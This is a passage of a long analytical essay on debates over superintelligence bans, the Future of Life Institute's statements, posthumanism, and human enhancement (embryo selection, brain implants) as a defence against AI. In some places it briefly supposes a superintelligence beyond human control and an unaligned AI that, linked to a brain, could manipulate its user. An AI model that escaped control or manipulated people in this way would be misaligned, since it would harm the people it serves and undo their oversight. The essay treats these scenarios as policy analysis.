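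AI has also advanced since Aguirre wrote that hard limits could keep its general capability at "approximately human level". By October 2026, Alexander could point to an unreleased OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At least in mathematics, keeping AI near the human level would now mean giving up a capability that already exists. Aguirre himself warns that withdrawing a system is exceedingly hard once people are using it.

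### What he would build instead

Aguirre would let AI development continue, but he wants it to produce "tool AI", which is powerful but lacks at least one of the three properties or has them only to a degree that people can control. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he suggests combining several limited systems into a larger one whose workings people can follow. Humans would make the key decisions. Where a system acted alone, its makers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify their figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematicians will eventually prove that some systems have particular safety features, such as a working off-switch.

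He thinks tools could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. For example, a chemist with excellent software can look for a new antibiotic without a machine that replaces her. He concedes that "immortality and the cure to all diseases" would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He answers that we can wait until superintelligence is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

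Whether "almost everyone" would survive the wait depends on its length. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would see some 600 million deaths, equal to 7% of the world's population. "Almost everyone" is a fair description of the remaining 93%. But most people who are now over fifty would die before a forty-year delay ended.

### Does Aguirre object to changing people?

At the start of the essay, Aguirre lists areas where humanity has already set limits, including human bioengineering, eugenics, nuclear technologies and space weapons. He uses them as evidence that people can decline to build things they know how to build. In a footnote, he adds that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. He does not argue that the limits on bioengineering should be stricter or permanent.

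He is more specific about the benefits that people pursuing superintelligence hope to get from it. He expects cures for disease and the reversal of ageing to be strongly positive, and finds it hard to argue against "being able to live longer if one chooses", which should satisfy someone who wants to live for 500 years. He calls genetic upgrades and mind uploads "double-edged", with potentially huge benefits and immense risks, and thinks they would be incredibly difficult to manage if they all arrived tomorrow. A cautious transhumanist might agree with him about those risks.

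In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also leaves open the option of going further with AI, given strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue". He even allows that people might one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines", if they were convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. That is close to the handover in *AI 2040*. But he insists that the decision stay human, and he wants humanity as a whole to make it deliberately, rather than a few companies in a race.

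### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text that many more people could sign. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates.

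The statement does not mention genes, implants or lifespan. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. If human enhancement worked, an AI would have to outperform the enhanced people too before it counted as superintelligence, so the same ban would permit more powerful AI than it does today.

Uploading is harder to classify. Suppose the uploaded schoolteacher asks for improvements until she outperforms everyone at everything. She is software, but she began as a human being, and it is unclear from the statement whether she counts as AI. This hardly matters in 2026, when nobody can be uploaded, but it would matter to posthumanists if the ban lasted a century.

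The introduction also lists the reasons for concern, from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to extinction. A signatory needs to share only one of them, such as Soares's fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone or a trade unionist's fear that it would take her members' jobs.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute followed this in March 2026 with a longer text. According to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), supporters wrote the text in several workshops and finalised it after meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. Supporting organisations included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio also endorsed it, as did the computer scientist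 Stuart Russell and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns in its preamble of a "race to replace". It mostly describes AI replacing people in relationships and work, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that superintelligence "by definition" could replace every human job. The preamble has one sentence about the species: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself."

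That sentence puts altering humanity next to replacing it, as though they were much the same offence. The document ends with a link to *The Merge*, a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman argued that joining with machines is probably our best hope, so the institute may have had him in mind. But the institute alone signed the preamble. The other signatories agreed only with "the spirit of" the 33 principles that follow, and these treat the two things very differently. Five of them have some bearing on a posthuman future:

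| Principle | What it requires | What it means for a posthumanist |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Is Non-Negotiable | Humanity stays in control, and humans choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. | Acceptable if posthumans count as part of humanity, which the text leaves open. |
| No Superintelligence Race | Nobody develops superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. | Delays any posthuman future that depends on superintelligence. |
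| Avoid Societal Lock-In | AI development must not severely limit humanity's options or irreversibly limit its agency. | Rules out any handover to AI that people could not reverse. |
| No AI Personhood | No AI becomes a legal person, and nobody designs one that deserves to be. | Rules out making new people as software. An upload might have no rights. |
| Psychological Privacy | AI may not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states. | Limits what a brain implant could do with its wearer's data, but permits the implant. |

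None of the 33 principles restricts human enhancement. A company could sell longevity drugs, edit embryos or put chips in people's brains without breaking any of them, as long as the AI it used complied. A transhumanist who wants only to improve human beings could therefore sign the principles, though she might dislike the preamble.

The personhood principle is the hardest for posthumanists to accept. Soares hopes humanity will build, befriend and become new sorts of minds. The principle would leave people free to become such minds by enhancing their own brains, but forbid them to build any that deserved rights. It would also forbid the conscious successor that Faggella hopes for. Supporters can defend the principle as prudence, since it would be wrong to switch off an AI that had a right to exist. But unlike the ban on superintelligence, the principle has no conditions for lifting it.

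Some supporters see the Declaration as a stand against transhumanism. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said in the announcement that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". But the Declaration itself contains no objection to enhancement.

### Torres's rival humanism

Torres also uses the word "pro-human" in the title of a manifesto directed partly at the AI safety movement. Torres refers journalists to this manifesto on the links between the TESCREAL movement and what Torres calls "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism", and cites it again when placing Alexander alongside Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists. Torres had already described the AI industry's aims as an "antihumanist project" in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). That work compares Thiel, who wants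 people to become immortal creatures fundamentally different from us, with the last century's eugenicists, whose plans concerned particular groups within the human species.

This humanism rejects altering humanity as well as replacing it, so it is closer to the Declaration's preamble than to its principles. Torres dislikes the newer term "AI successionism" for the same reason, since it covers people who would leave the world to machines but not those who want posthumans to take over from our species as "extensions of us".

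The political strategies differ too. The institute seeks allies from Bannon to the teachers' union and asks them to agree on AI, whatever they think about posthumans. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, plans an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would warn newly elected progressives in Congress about the ideologies behind the AI race. Torres's institute would presumably choose allies by their beliefs about humanity's future, which would exclude Soares even though he wants a ban.

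A coalition that ignores such beliefs can grow much faster, and it needs many supporters to get a treaty. But Torres has reason to care about motives, because people who support a law for different reasons may stop agreeing on it when circumstances change.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Suppose a nun and a computer scientist both sign the 2025 statement. The nun thinks nobody should ever build a superintelligence, while the scientist hopes to build one in 2050. They want the same law in 2027, and they can ask for it together because the statement calls for a ban only until certain conditions are met. Neither has deceived the other, since the nun either expects that the conditions will never be met or considers a conditional ban better than none.

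They would start to disagree when someone had to apply the conditions. The texts do not specify who decides that scientists have reached a consensus, how large a majority counts as strong public buy-in, or whether American voters can give it on behalf of Brazilians. The nun could keep the ban in place forever by persuading enough people to withhold support. She would also benefit if the ban continued until governments repealed it, while he would benefit if it expired unless they renewed it.

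The 2025 statement requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, while the Declaration requires only a consensus that it *can* be. Scientists might agree that a careful international project could build it safely, yet expect the company actually building it to fail. That would meet the Declaration's scientific condition but not the statement's.

Both texts also require superintelligence to be controllable, and this is the requirement on which humanists and posthumanists agree least. Aguirre thinks that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he has some hope for machines built by entirely different methods. If he is right and those methods fail, the scientific condition can never be met and the temporary ban is permanent. The handover in *AI 2040* would also fail the condition, because its supporters want AIs that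 deserve trust, and an AI can be trustworthy without being under anyone's control. A posthumanist who would accept a superintelligence that was safe but beyond human control would therefore be signing a stricter ban than she wants if she signed either text.

### Alexander's objection to a permanent ban

Alexander made his objection while arguing that the danger is real. He spends most of his open letter of October 2026 trying to persuade Pinker, who had turned down a public debate, that AI will keep getting more intelligent and that there is no good reason to expect it to stop at the human level. In the passage that Torres quotes, Alexander contrasts Plan A, which would give scientists "the time and resources they need to solve the alignment problem", with banning smarter-than-human AI for ever, which he says would mean a "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

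The institute's texts propose neither. They call for a ban on superintelligence that could be lifted under certain conditions, and Plan A would also delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander and the signatories could therefore support much the same law for more than a decade.

His "early grave" is the stronger half of the objection. He may mean that a civilisation without superintelligence would eventually succumb to some other disaster, such as an engineered plague. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving a ten-year ban, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. This is a good argument against a permanent ban if only superintelligence could reduce the risk, but better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons would reduce it too.

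The "childhood" half assumes that a civilisation has a normal adult state, and that reaching it requires machines cleverer than people. Will Solfiac rejected this in a post on X that Torres also quotes. He found it "quite shocking" how many people in AI safety prefer human disempowerment, by way of an AI utopia, to "simply carrying on our real story of progress". Global life expectancy roughly doubled during the twentieth century without the help of any mind greater than a human one. If human civilisation could do the same again, it might be wrong to call it a child.

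Alexander could reply that progress of this kind may run out, and that some problems may be too hard for us. Solfiac also conflates opposing a permanent ban with wanting AIs to govern. Aguirre opposes a permanent ban without wanting AIs to govern, since he leaves open the possibility of a controllable AGI. But Alexander has helped to set out Plan A, which ends with people handing most important decisions to AIs, so Solfiac had reason to be alarmed.

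Torres takes the passage to mean that failing to build superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. That is a fair reading of "permanent". If Torres is right that almost nobody wants AI or other digital posthumans to take over, most people disagree with Alexander's side. His side would have to persuade them, and Torres doubts that it can.

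### Suppose that safety is proved

Imagine that a ban has held until 2045. Researchers then prove, to the satisfaction of every serious critic, that a particular superintelligence would never harm people and would always shut down when asked. Every country holds a vote on whether to build it.

Aguirre has written that humanity as a whole should make this choice, so he would want the vote to go ahead. He has not said how he would vote, so the rest is inference. He would probably ask who would give the machine its orders, because he thinks even obedient AGI could concentrate power and frighten rival countries into war. Proof that the machine obeyed would make this question more urgent. If a treaty shared control of the machine fairly, he might well vote yes.

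Alexander wants humanity to solve the alignment problem and then "enter the future with confidence", so he would very likely vote yes. If the public voted no, he could accept the result and argue for another vote in ten years without contradicting his letter. He would presumably object if the refusal bound every later generation.

The principled opponent of enhancement is an imaginary voter, so all her answers are inferred. She believes that nobody should go beyond normal human limits, even if they could do so safely. She would therefore vote against the machine if it would help anyone who asked to upload their mind, despite the proof that it was safe. If its makers had instead designed it to cure diseases and refuse all requests for enhancement, her principle would give her no reason to oppose it, though she might still fear that people would worship it or stop working.

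She might even prefer this machine to no machine at all, if it could also stop everyone else from building one that would enhance people. In that case, posthumanists who accept the loss claim would have the stronger reason to vote no.

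## Could enhancing humans protect them from AI?

Some AI-risk thinkers believe people might need enhancement to survive. If they are right, principled opponents of enhancement face a harder choice. Several of these thinkers also hope for a posthuman future for its own sake, but in this argument enhancement is only a means of survival. One proposal is to stop AI development and raise human intelligence until people can make superintelligence safe. Another is to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep pace with AI. This second proposal appeals mostly to those who doubt that anyone can stop AI development.

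### Stop AI, then make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares favour the first proposal. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the alignment problem looks solvable in principle but is far beyond today's researchers, who cannot even tell reliably when they have a solution. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they had found the way to make gold. Failed experiments usually correct such mistakes, but they argue that the first failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so someone has to get the answer right mostly by thinking, as Einstein did with general relativity.

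Many AI researchers hope that AI will work out how to build a safe superintelligence for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would itself be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather trust enhanced people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein. Such people would have much the same brains and emotions as the rest of us, and they would only need to solve the problem, not become superintelligent themselves. They would hardly be posthuman, so someone who dislikes a posthuman future could still support the plan.

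The plan assumes that greater intelligence would cure overconfidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. But Isaac Newton, one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they want people who surpass Newton, but his example suggests that judgement is partly separate from intelligence.

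Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now promotes genetic enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he applies a test that Bostrom helped to devise and asks whether humanity would be safer from AI if people were less intelligent. If not, raising intelligence would probably help, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not a proof. One could also argue that lower intelligence would make humanity safer, since slightly less intelligent people might not have invented computers yet.

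He takes seriously the objection that some enhanced people would build dangerous AI sooner. His best reply is that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone can cut a patient open, for example, but only a trained surgeon can help her by doing it. Extra intelligence should therefore help alignment more than it helps reckless AI development. He also thinks that a world with millions of geniuses working on cancer would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and that smarter leaders of AI companies would be more likely to see the danger.

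Even if he is right, alignment could still come too late. Suppose that building superintelligence would take another five years and aligning it another fifty. If enhancement made the work on superintelligence twice as fast and the work on alignment five times as fast, superintelligence would arrive in two and a half years and alignment in ten.

### What the technology can do in 2026

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A couple makes several embryos by IVF, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and a computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict the child's traits. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence.

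Embryo selection would probably raise intelligence only modestly. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, and that outside organisations question the model's accuracy. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be only about seven points above the average of the ten. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten would gain about 2.5 points. Better genetic data should raise that figure, but Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that even with very good prediction, choosing the best of ten would gain about 11.5 points and the best of a hundred about 19.

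A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained seven points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about four times as many would score above 145. Only about one person in 740 scores that high today, so such scores would still be rare.

Larger gains would need methods that are not yet ready. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025), also by Benson-Tilsen, covers both selection and editing. One approach would repeat selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory before anyone had a baby. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points.

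Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but he targeted only one gene, and intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 correct edits.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is now "epigenomic correction", which means giving an engineered cell the chemical marks it needs to become a healthy baby. These marks control which genes a cell uses. He considers several methods plausible within two decades.

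Brain interfaces could help people who are already adults. In January 2024 Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, put a device with 1,024 electrodes into Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. He learned to move a cursor and play computer chess by thought. The implant restored his control of a computer but did not make him better at chess. No one yet has a sound basis for estimating how many IQ points such a device could add to a healthy person.

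Other methods of enhancing adults may also be slow to develop, according to a 2026 *FAQ* that answers the objection that AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, and an experiment on one volunteer might take a year to produce a single result. Geneticists, by contrast, can learn from the billions of people already alive.

### A child born in 2028

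In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), six forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at almost every task before 2028.

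A child whose parents select her embryo in 2027 will be born in 2028 and turn 20 in 2048, 21 years after the forecast date. A stronger method that became available in 2040 would take longer still:

| Stage of life | Today's embryo selection | Stronger method, ready in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 2028 | 2041 |
| Turns 20 | 2048 | 2061 |
| Finishes a doctorate at 27 | 2055 | 2068 |
| Has done 20 years of research | 2075 | 2088 |

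Even the delay in *AI 2040* would be far too short, because it would end when the first child was twelve and before the second was born.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers would probably need years or decades without an AI race. They therefore want to shut down the AI companies first. MIRI's *The Problem* similarly suggests that alignment could take several generations of researchers, and that the world probably doesn't have that long.

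The halt would also have to last. If a ban that began in 2027 had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 62% chance of lasting until 2075. If the annual risk of collapse were 5%, the chance of lasting that long would be less than 9%.

Some advocates of enhancement expect AI to advance more slowly. Mother Jones (2026) reports that Benson-Tilsen sees about a 20% chance that AGI will decide humans are in its way by 2050. The *FAQ* argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying human work and are still poor at forming good new concepts. This argument became harder to maintain after an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no human solution to copy.

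The *FAQ* estimates the benefit of faster progress on enhancement. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people could make the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, humanity's chance of surviving until then would rise from 7.7% to 12.9%, so the earlier date would save it in about 5% of cases. If the yearly chance were 10%, the benefit would fall to about 1%. At 50%, which is closer to what the AI Futures Project expects, humanity would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving even 20 years. The *FAQ* itself calls genetic enhancement "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

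Its better argument is that a halt needs a plan for what comes after it. If enhancement will eventually make people safe, having it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. This gives people a reason to work on enhancement during a halt, but it doesn't help bring one about.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who want to shut down frontier AI can argue later about whether to outlaw human enhancement or subsidise it.

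### Joining brains to computers

Sam Altman set out the second proposal in "The Merge", a 2017 essay reprinted in The WinePress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine Will 'Merge'*. He argued that if humans and AI were separate species and both wanted to dominate the planet, they would come into conflict, so they would do better as one team. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media were steering what people did and felt. He said it might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

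Altman has kept the idea but softened how he presents it. In a 2025 blog post quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with the 2017 essay. The two statements are compatible if merged people still count as people, though Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* assumes they would not.

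Musk's case for Neuralink is that a fast link between brain and computer would let human wishes keep guiding AI as it improved. People take in a great deal through their eyes but can reply only by talking or typing, which is extremely slow for a computer. However, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and action run at only about ten bits per second, even though the senses gather vastly more. If they are right, the bottleneck is mostly in the brain itself, so a faster link would not remove it.

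Another argument for merging is political. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will accept the risks of AI instead, and that they will need to merge with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world.

The main objection is that the human part of a merged system would slow it down. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI can do each in one second. A merged worker lets her AI do 90 of them but spends a minute thinking about each of the other ten. She takes 690 seconds, while the AI alone takes 100. Unless her ten decisions are much better than the AI's, a company that used the AI alone would outcompete her employer.

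Something like this has happened in chess. In the mid-2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the best programs playing alone. The programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing at ordinary playing speeds.

Supporters of merging can reply that the human's role is to decide what the system is for, much as a passenger chooses a taxi's destination without making it go faster. This is a good reply if the AI tries to do what the human wants. If it doesn't, connecting it to her brain won't make it obey, and might let it manipulate her more directly than a phone can. Soon after Altman's essay appeared, the software engineer Alex Hudson (2017) made the related point that the merge assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

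Merging therefore does not avoid the alignment problem. Even with a perfectly obedient AI, competition would reward people for leaving more of their decisions to it. Governments could forbid AI systems from acting without a human partner, but enforcing that would require much of the control that advocates of merging hope to avoid. People could also replace their slow neurons with faster artificial ones, but that raises the same old dispute as uploading, over whether they would survive the change.

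### Eugenics and inequality

The genetic proposal raises ethical problems even if it works. Torres uses the charge of "digital eugenics" against plans to replace our species with posthumans, so it does not settle whether parents may select embryos. But Torres also quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether, once people could have transhuman children, choosing an ordinary child would be like deliberately having "a very crippled child". Disabled people have good reason to be alarmed by that comparison.

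Advocates answer that parents would make the choices. In *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), Benson-Tilsen defines reprogenetics, his preferred term, as biotechnology that empowers parents to make genetic choices for their future children. Parental choice is very different from the twentieth-century programmes under which American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. But Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that embryo-screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

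The safety argument for enhancement could add pressure from the state. Yudkowsky and Soares write of carefully creating "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence. A government that believed everyone's survival depended on such a team might not let parents decide whether to enhance their children.

Human enhancement might not require forcing anyone. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But people who want to spare a child the disadvantage of a low IQ might not want to select for an exceptionally high one.

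Some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford, as D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring*. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a small group with sole access to enhancement could use it to escape society's control. He wants to make enhancement widely available, so that the majority also becomes better at restraining the few who would misuse it. Even then, families who bought it early would keep their head start.

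### Consent and misuse

No child consents to her genes, whether or not her parents choose them. A child born through embryo selection has little ground for complaint, because otherwise a different child would have been born. Editing changes an embryo that could have developed without it, so an error could harm someone who would otherwise have been healthy, and she might pass the error on to her own children.

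The *FAQ* suggests that genetic enhancement probably would not need testing from start to finish, because the useful variants already occur in living people. But nobody has ever had hundreds of the rarer variants together, so the effects of combining them would first be tested in heavily edited children.

Children enhanced in the hope that they would solve alignment might choose other careers, such as music, and some might work for AI companies. Advocates would not force them into alignment research, but hope that enough would choose it. Advocates also expect wisdom and sanity to be harder to engineer than intelligence, so those qualities would have to arise by chance. If one enhanced child in a hundred had them, and one in twenty of those went into alignment, a team of 100 researchers would require 200,000 enhanced children.

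Enhanced people might also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this worry reasonable but think the problem is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. They would start with people who are visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives. That could work for adult volunteers, but there is no proven way to make adults much more intelligent. Nobody can tell which embryos will grow up to be altruistic. An institution could choose the kindest once they had grown up, but those it turned away might be just as intelligent.

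## How common is the wish for a posthuman future?

The idea of enhancing people to protect them from AI comes from a small circle, and several supporters of the idea also hope for a posthuman future for its own sake. Nobody knows how many other AI-risk thinkers share that hope, because no published survey appears to have covered the question. The indirect evidence concerns five quite different groups: the founders of the field, rationalists and effective altruists, AI researchers who take extinction risk seriously, signatories of public statements, and the general public.

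### The founders

Wanting a posthuman future was the normal view among the founders of the AI-risk field. Few people wrote at length about extinction by AI before about 2005, so readers can check each writer's views individually. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the most influential of them, both want a posthuman future. Joy is the best-known exception, but he never joined the field that grew up around Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

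The founders' opinions are the easiest to look up, but they are a poor guide to the opinions of people who came later. Suppose 1,000 people publicly argue that AI could destroy humanity, and 20 of them are famous. If 15 of the famous people and 100 of the other 980 wanted a posthuman future, a journalist who read only the famous ones would estimate the share at 75%, when the true figure would be 11.5%.

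Contact with the founders doesn't reveal what someone wants either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page debate about strategy from October 2013 between Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, so the debate is good evidence that he worried about superintelligence long before he had a company to promote. It doesn't show that he was a transhumanist, because people can discuss how to avoid extinction with transhumanists without sharing their other goals.

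### Rationalists and effective altruists

Users of LessWrong have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. Some of the questions are about cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope that future medicine will revive them. The 2024 survey had 279 respondents, though not all of them answered every question:

| Question in 2024 | Number answering | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
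| Are you signed up for cryonics? | 262 | 5% had signed up, 25% would like to, 36% were still considering it and 30% did not want to. | A wish to live longer, which is at most a thin form of the aspiration claim |
| How likely is it that cryonics will work for someone frozen today? | 241 | The median answer was 10%. | A forecast, and none of the four claims |
| How likely is it that someone alive today will reach the age of 1,000? | 242 | The median answer was 25%. | A forecast, and none of the four claims |
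| How much would you pay for five extra IQ points? | 186 | The median answer was $20,000. | A wish for modest enhancement, which suggests support for the permission claim |

The question about IQ is the most revealing, although the organiser asked it as one of four linked questions to test whether people put consistent prices on things. Half of those who answered would pay at least $20,000 for five more IQ points, so many LessWrong users clearly want to be cleverer. But five points would leave almost all of them well within the normal human range, and people can want something for themselves without thinking that humanity should have it.

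Forecasts are even weaker evidence, because someone who longs to be revived and someone who finds the idea grotesque could both give the same probability that cryonics will work. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, respondents were asked for the probability that an average person frozen today will return to life, assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The most common answer in 2014 was 10%.

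People's forecasts do not even predict what they do. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that in the 2012 survey, about a sixth of the site's long-standing users had signed up for cryonics and none of the newcomers had, even though the long-standing users thought it less likely to work. Perhaps the long-standing users had thought harder about it and decided that even a small chance was worth the money.

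The 2016 survey was much larger, with 2,565 respondents, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. Most respondents also said they would consider having a child genetically modified. Of all these survey questions, that one is the closest to the permission claim. None of them was about whether it would be good for humanity to become posthuman, or whether a future without posthumans would be a catastrophe.

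LessWrong users are also not the same group as AI-risk thinkers. In 2024 only 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta". Respondents were also self-selected, since anyone who used the site could answer. People who fill in a long questionnaire about cryonics and IQ may well be more enthusiastic about both than the average user.

Surveys of effective altruists mostly ask which causes deserve more money and attention. In their report on one of these surveys, Moss and Schmiess list anti-ageing research with education and public health among the further causes that respondents suggested, so it was evidently not one of the movement's main priorities. But an effective altruist could want to live for 500 years and still think that malaria nets were a better use of her donations, so these priorities don't show what respondents hope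 for.

The closest thing to a survey of AI-risk thinkers took place in February 2026, at a meeting of AI safety leaders. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers also asked when AGI would arrive and how the field should divide its resources, but they didn't ask whether respondents wanted a posthuman future. Answers to that question could have settled much of the dispute about posthumanism.

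### AI researchers who take the risk seriously

Katja Grace's research project has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the most recent survey, from 2024. According to Alexander, over half of the 1,580 gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that most of them were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

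This is strong evidence that concern about extinction has spread far beyond the transhumanists who first wrote about it. It seems very unlikely that half the people who publish at these conferences have absorbed Bostrom's classification of existential risks.

The survey doesn't tell us what AI researchers hope for, because the organisers ask how good or bad the effects of AI will be without asking what would make them good. In the previous survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Their example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing. Two researchers could both put 40% on that outcome even if one wanted to upload her mind and the other, a Catholic who hoped for a cure for malaria, thought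 uploading was a kind of suicide.

Answers to policy questions also don't show whether someone wants a posthuman future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Soares and Torres both want to stop it, but only Soares has posthuman hopes.

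Most of these researchers became worried about AI either through AI-risk thinkers or on their own. They are not AI-risk thinkers themselves, because they have never argued in public that AI poses a risk.

### People who sign public statements

Public statements have attracted far more people than the founders did. Bristow and colleagues note that the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, drew more than 30,000 signatures. Nobody has surveyed the signatories about their views on human enhancement.

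The signatures themselves are weak evidence of how common the wish is, because a signature shows only that someone was willing to support a text. For example, the endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, listed alongside the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), include Joe Allen, the critic of transhumanism from *War Room*; Malo Bourgon of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and London Futurists, a discussion group whose chair, David Wood, has long supported transhumanism.

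Both London Futurists and evangelicals endorsed the Declaration, so endorsing it implies neither rejecting posthumanism nor accepting the TESCREAL bundle. Bourgon's signature also does not show whether he shares Yudkowsky's hopes.

Some endorsers do not accept the whole text. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of its "animating vision" but added that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Several organisations also appear on the list twice, so counting the signatures takes some care.

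### The general public

The Future of Life Institute's poll surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The main question offered two visions. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for the harm they do. In the second, AI progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first vision by 80% to 10%, with support from 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

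The institute campaigns for the first vision, and the pairing makes it very easy to choose. A voter who cared only about protecting children had to accept the whole package, and nobody could choose fast progress with strict liability. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a 70-point gap, but different wording might well have produced a smaller gap.

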